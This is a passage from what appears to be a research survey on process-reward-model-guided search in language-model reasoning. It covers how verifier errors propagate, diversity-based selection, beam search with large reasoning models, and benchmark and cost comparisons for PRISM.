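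Cinquin and colleagues blame the intermediate scores. The correlation between the PRM's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, which supports the assumption that late scores are more informative. Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect verifier, because any score predicts the answer less well when more steps remain. The correlation was also lower on problems unlike those in the PRM's training data.

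When the same PRM guides the search and chooses the answer, the final choice repeats earlier mistakes. If the PRM scores a wrong approach too highly, the search copies candidates that use it and drops others, and the PRM then scores that approach too highly again at the end. A vote may not help, because if 20 of 32 final candidates descend from one wrong step, they can outvote 12 correct ones despite amounting to little more than one independent sample. A proof checker or a set of software tests avoids this problem because its results don't depend on the PRM. A different learned verifier might also help if it makes different mistakes.

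A search can reduce the damage by keeping some variety throughout. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) select a group of prefixes that have high PRM scores but differ from one another. Their method looks for a group that would still be good if the scores were somewhat wrong, and it requires no retraining. They report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, and the best result among the methods they compared in 14 of 16 settings. So variety can help even without an exact checker, probably because it prevents one overrated approach from filling the final set.

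### Search with large reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length may be harder to guide. They often make a mistake and then start again, so a PRM that judges individual steps could make the search discard solutions before the model corrects them.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, using AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply at beam widths above 2. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, it stayed flat or declined. These results may not apply to PRM-guided search, because the beam search ranked prefixes by the model's own probabilities and used no verifier. On MR-BEN, ranking by perplexity had also failed to help smaller models, while a PRM did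 help.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that the models differ in how answer length relates to accuracy. On hard problems, R1 was correct in 61% of its short answers and 48% of its long ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 22% and 45%. A search that tends to drop long solutions could therefore help R1 and harm Qwen3-32B.

*PRISM* (2026) is more encouraging, although its method scores finished solutions instead of prefixes. It starts with ten answers from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. The same model, with a different prompt, checks each step of every answer, and its comments are converted into a score. When the effective sample size falls below half the population, the method resamples the answers in proportion to their scores raised to a power. The model then uses the comments to rewrite each answer. The method keeps every rewrite that raises the score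 and some that lower it, and it repeats the whole process five times.

No answer may take up more than 30% of the population. Without this limit, a single answer would have filled the whole population 28% of the time on AIME problems. The table shows accuracy in percent and the estimated total cost of the three tests. HMMT is another mathematics competition, and Recursive Self-Aggregation repeatedly combines several answers into new ones without a verifier.

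| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
| Majority vote of 10 | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Vote of 10 weighted by score | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation, majority vote | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |

PRISM gains 13 points over a majority vote on AIME but uses nearly eight times the compute. Weighting the original ten answers by score adds almost nothing, so most of the gain must come from resampling and rewriting. Recursive Self-Aggregation gets a similar gain without step-level scores. PRISM scores 2.2 points higher than that method on AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30, and 2.8 points higher on GPQA, but 2.4 points lower on HMMT. It also uses two thirds more compute. Its advantage was clearer on one of two sets of programming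 problems (80.3% against 74.2%) than on the other (72.8% against 71.1%).

The scores may be most useful when correct answers are rare. On GPQA questions where few of the ten original answers were correct, *PRISM* reports much higher accuracy than methods that pull every candidate toward the majority answer. Those methods tend to eliminate correct answers that are in the minority, which a good score can preserve.

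Better verifiers still improve searches over prefixes, at least with small models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used beam search with Qwen3-1.7B, keeping four prefixes and sampling 12 continuations from each. Replacing a verifier trained only on final outcomes with a new PRM raised accuracy by 4.9 points on both MATH500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. This compares verifiers, so it doesn't show how much the search itself adds. Value-Guided Search, with its 1.5-billion-parameter model, remains the best evidence that scoring unfinished reasoning can beat independent sampling.

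The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists compute and the quality of reward models as the main obstacles, and notes that the extra compute is a bigger problem with strong models that already overthink simple questions. None of these studies used a PRM to guide a large model's unfinished reasoning and compared the result with independent answers using the same compute, so it is unclear whether step-level guidance still helps such models.
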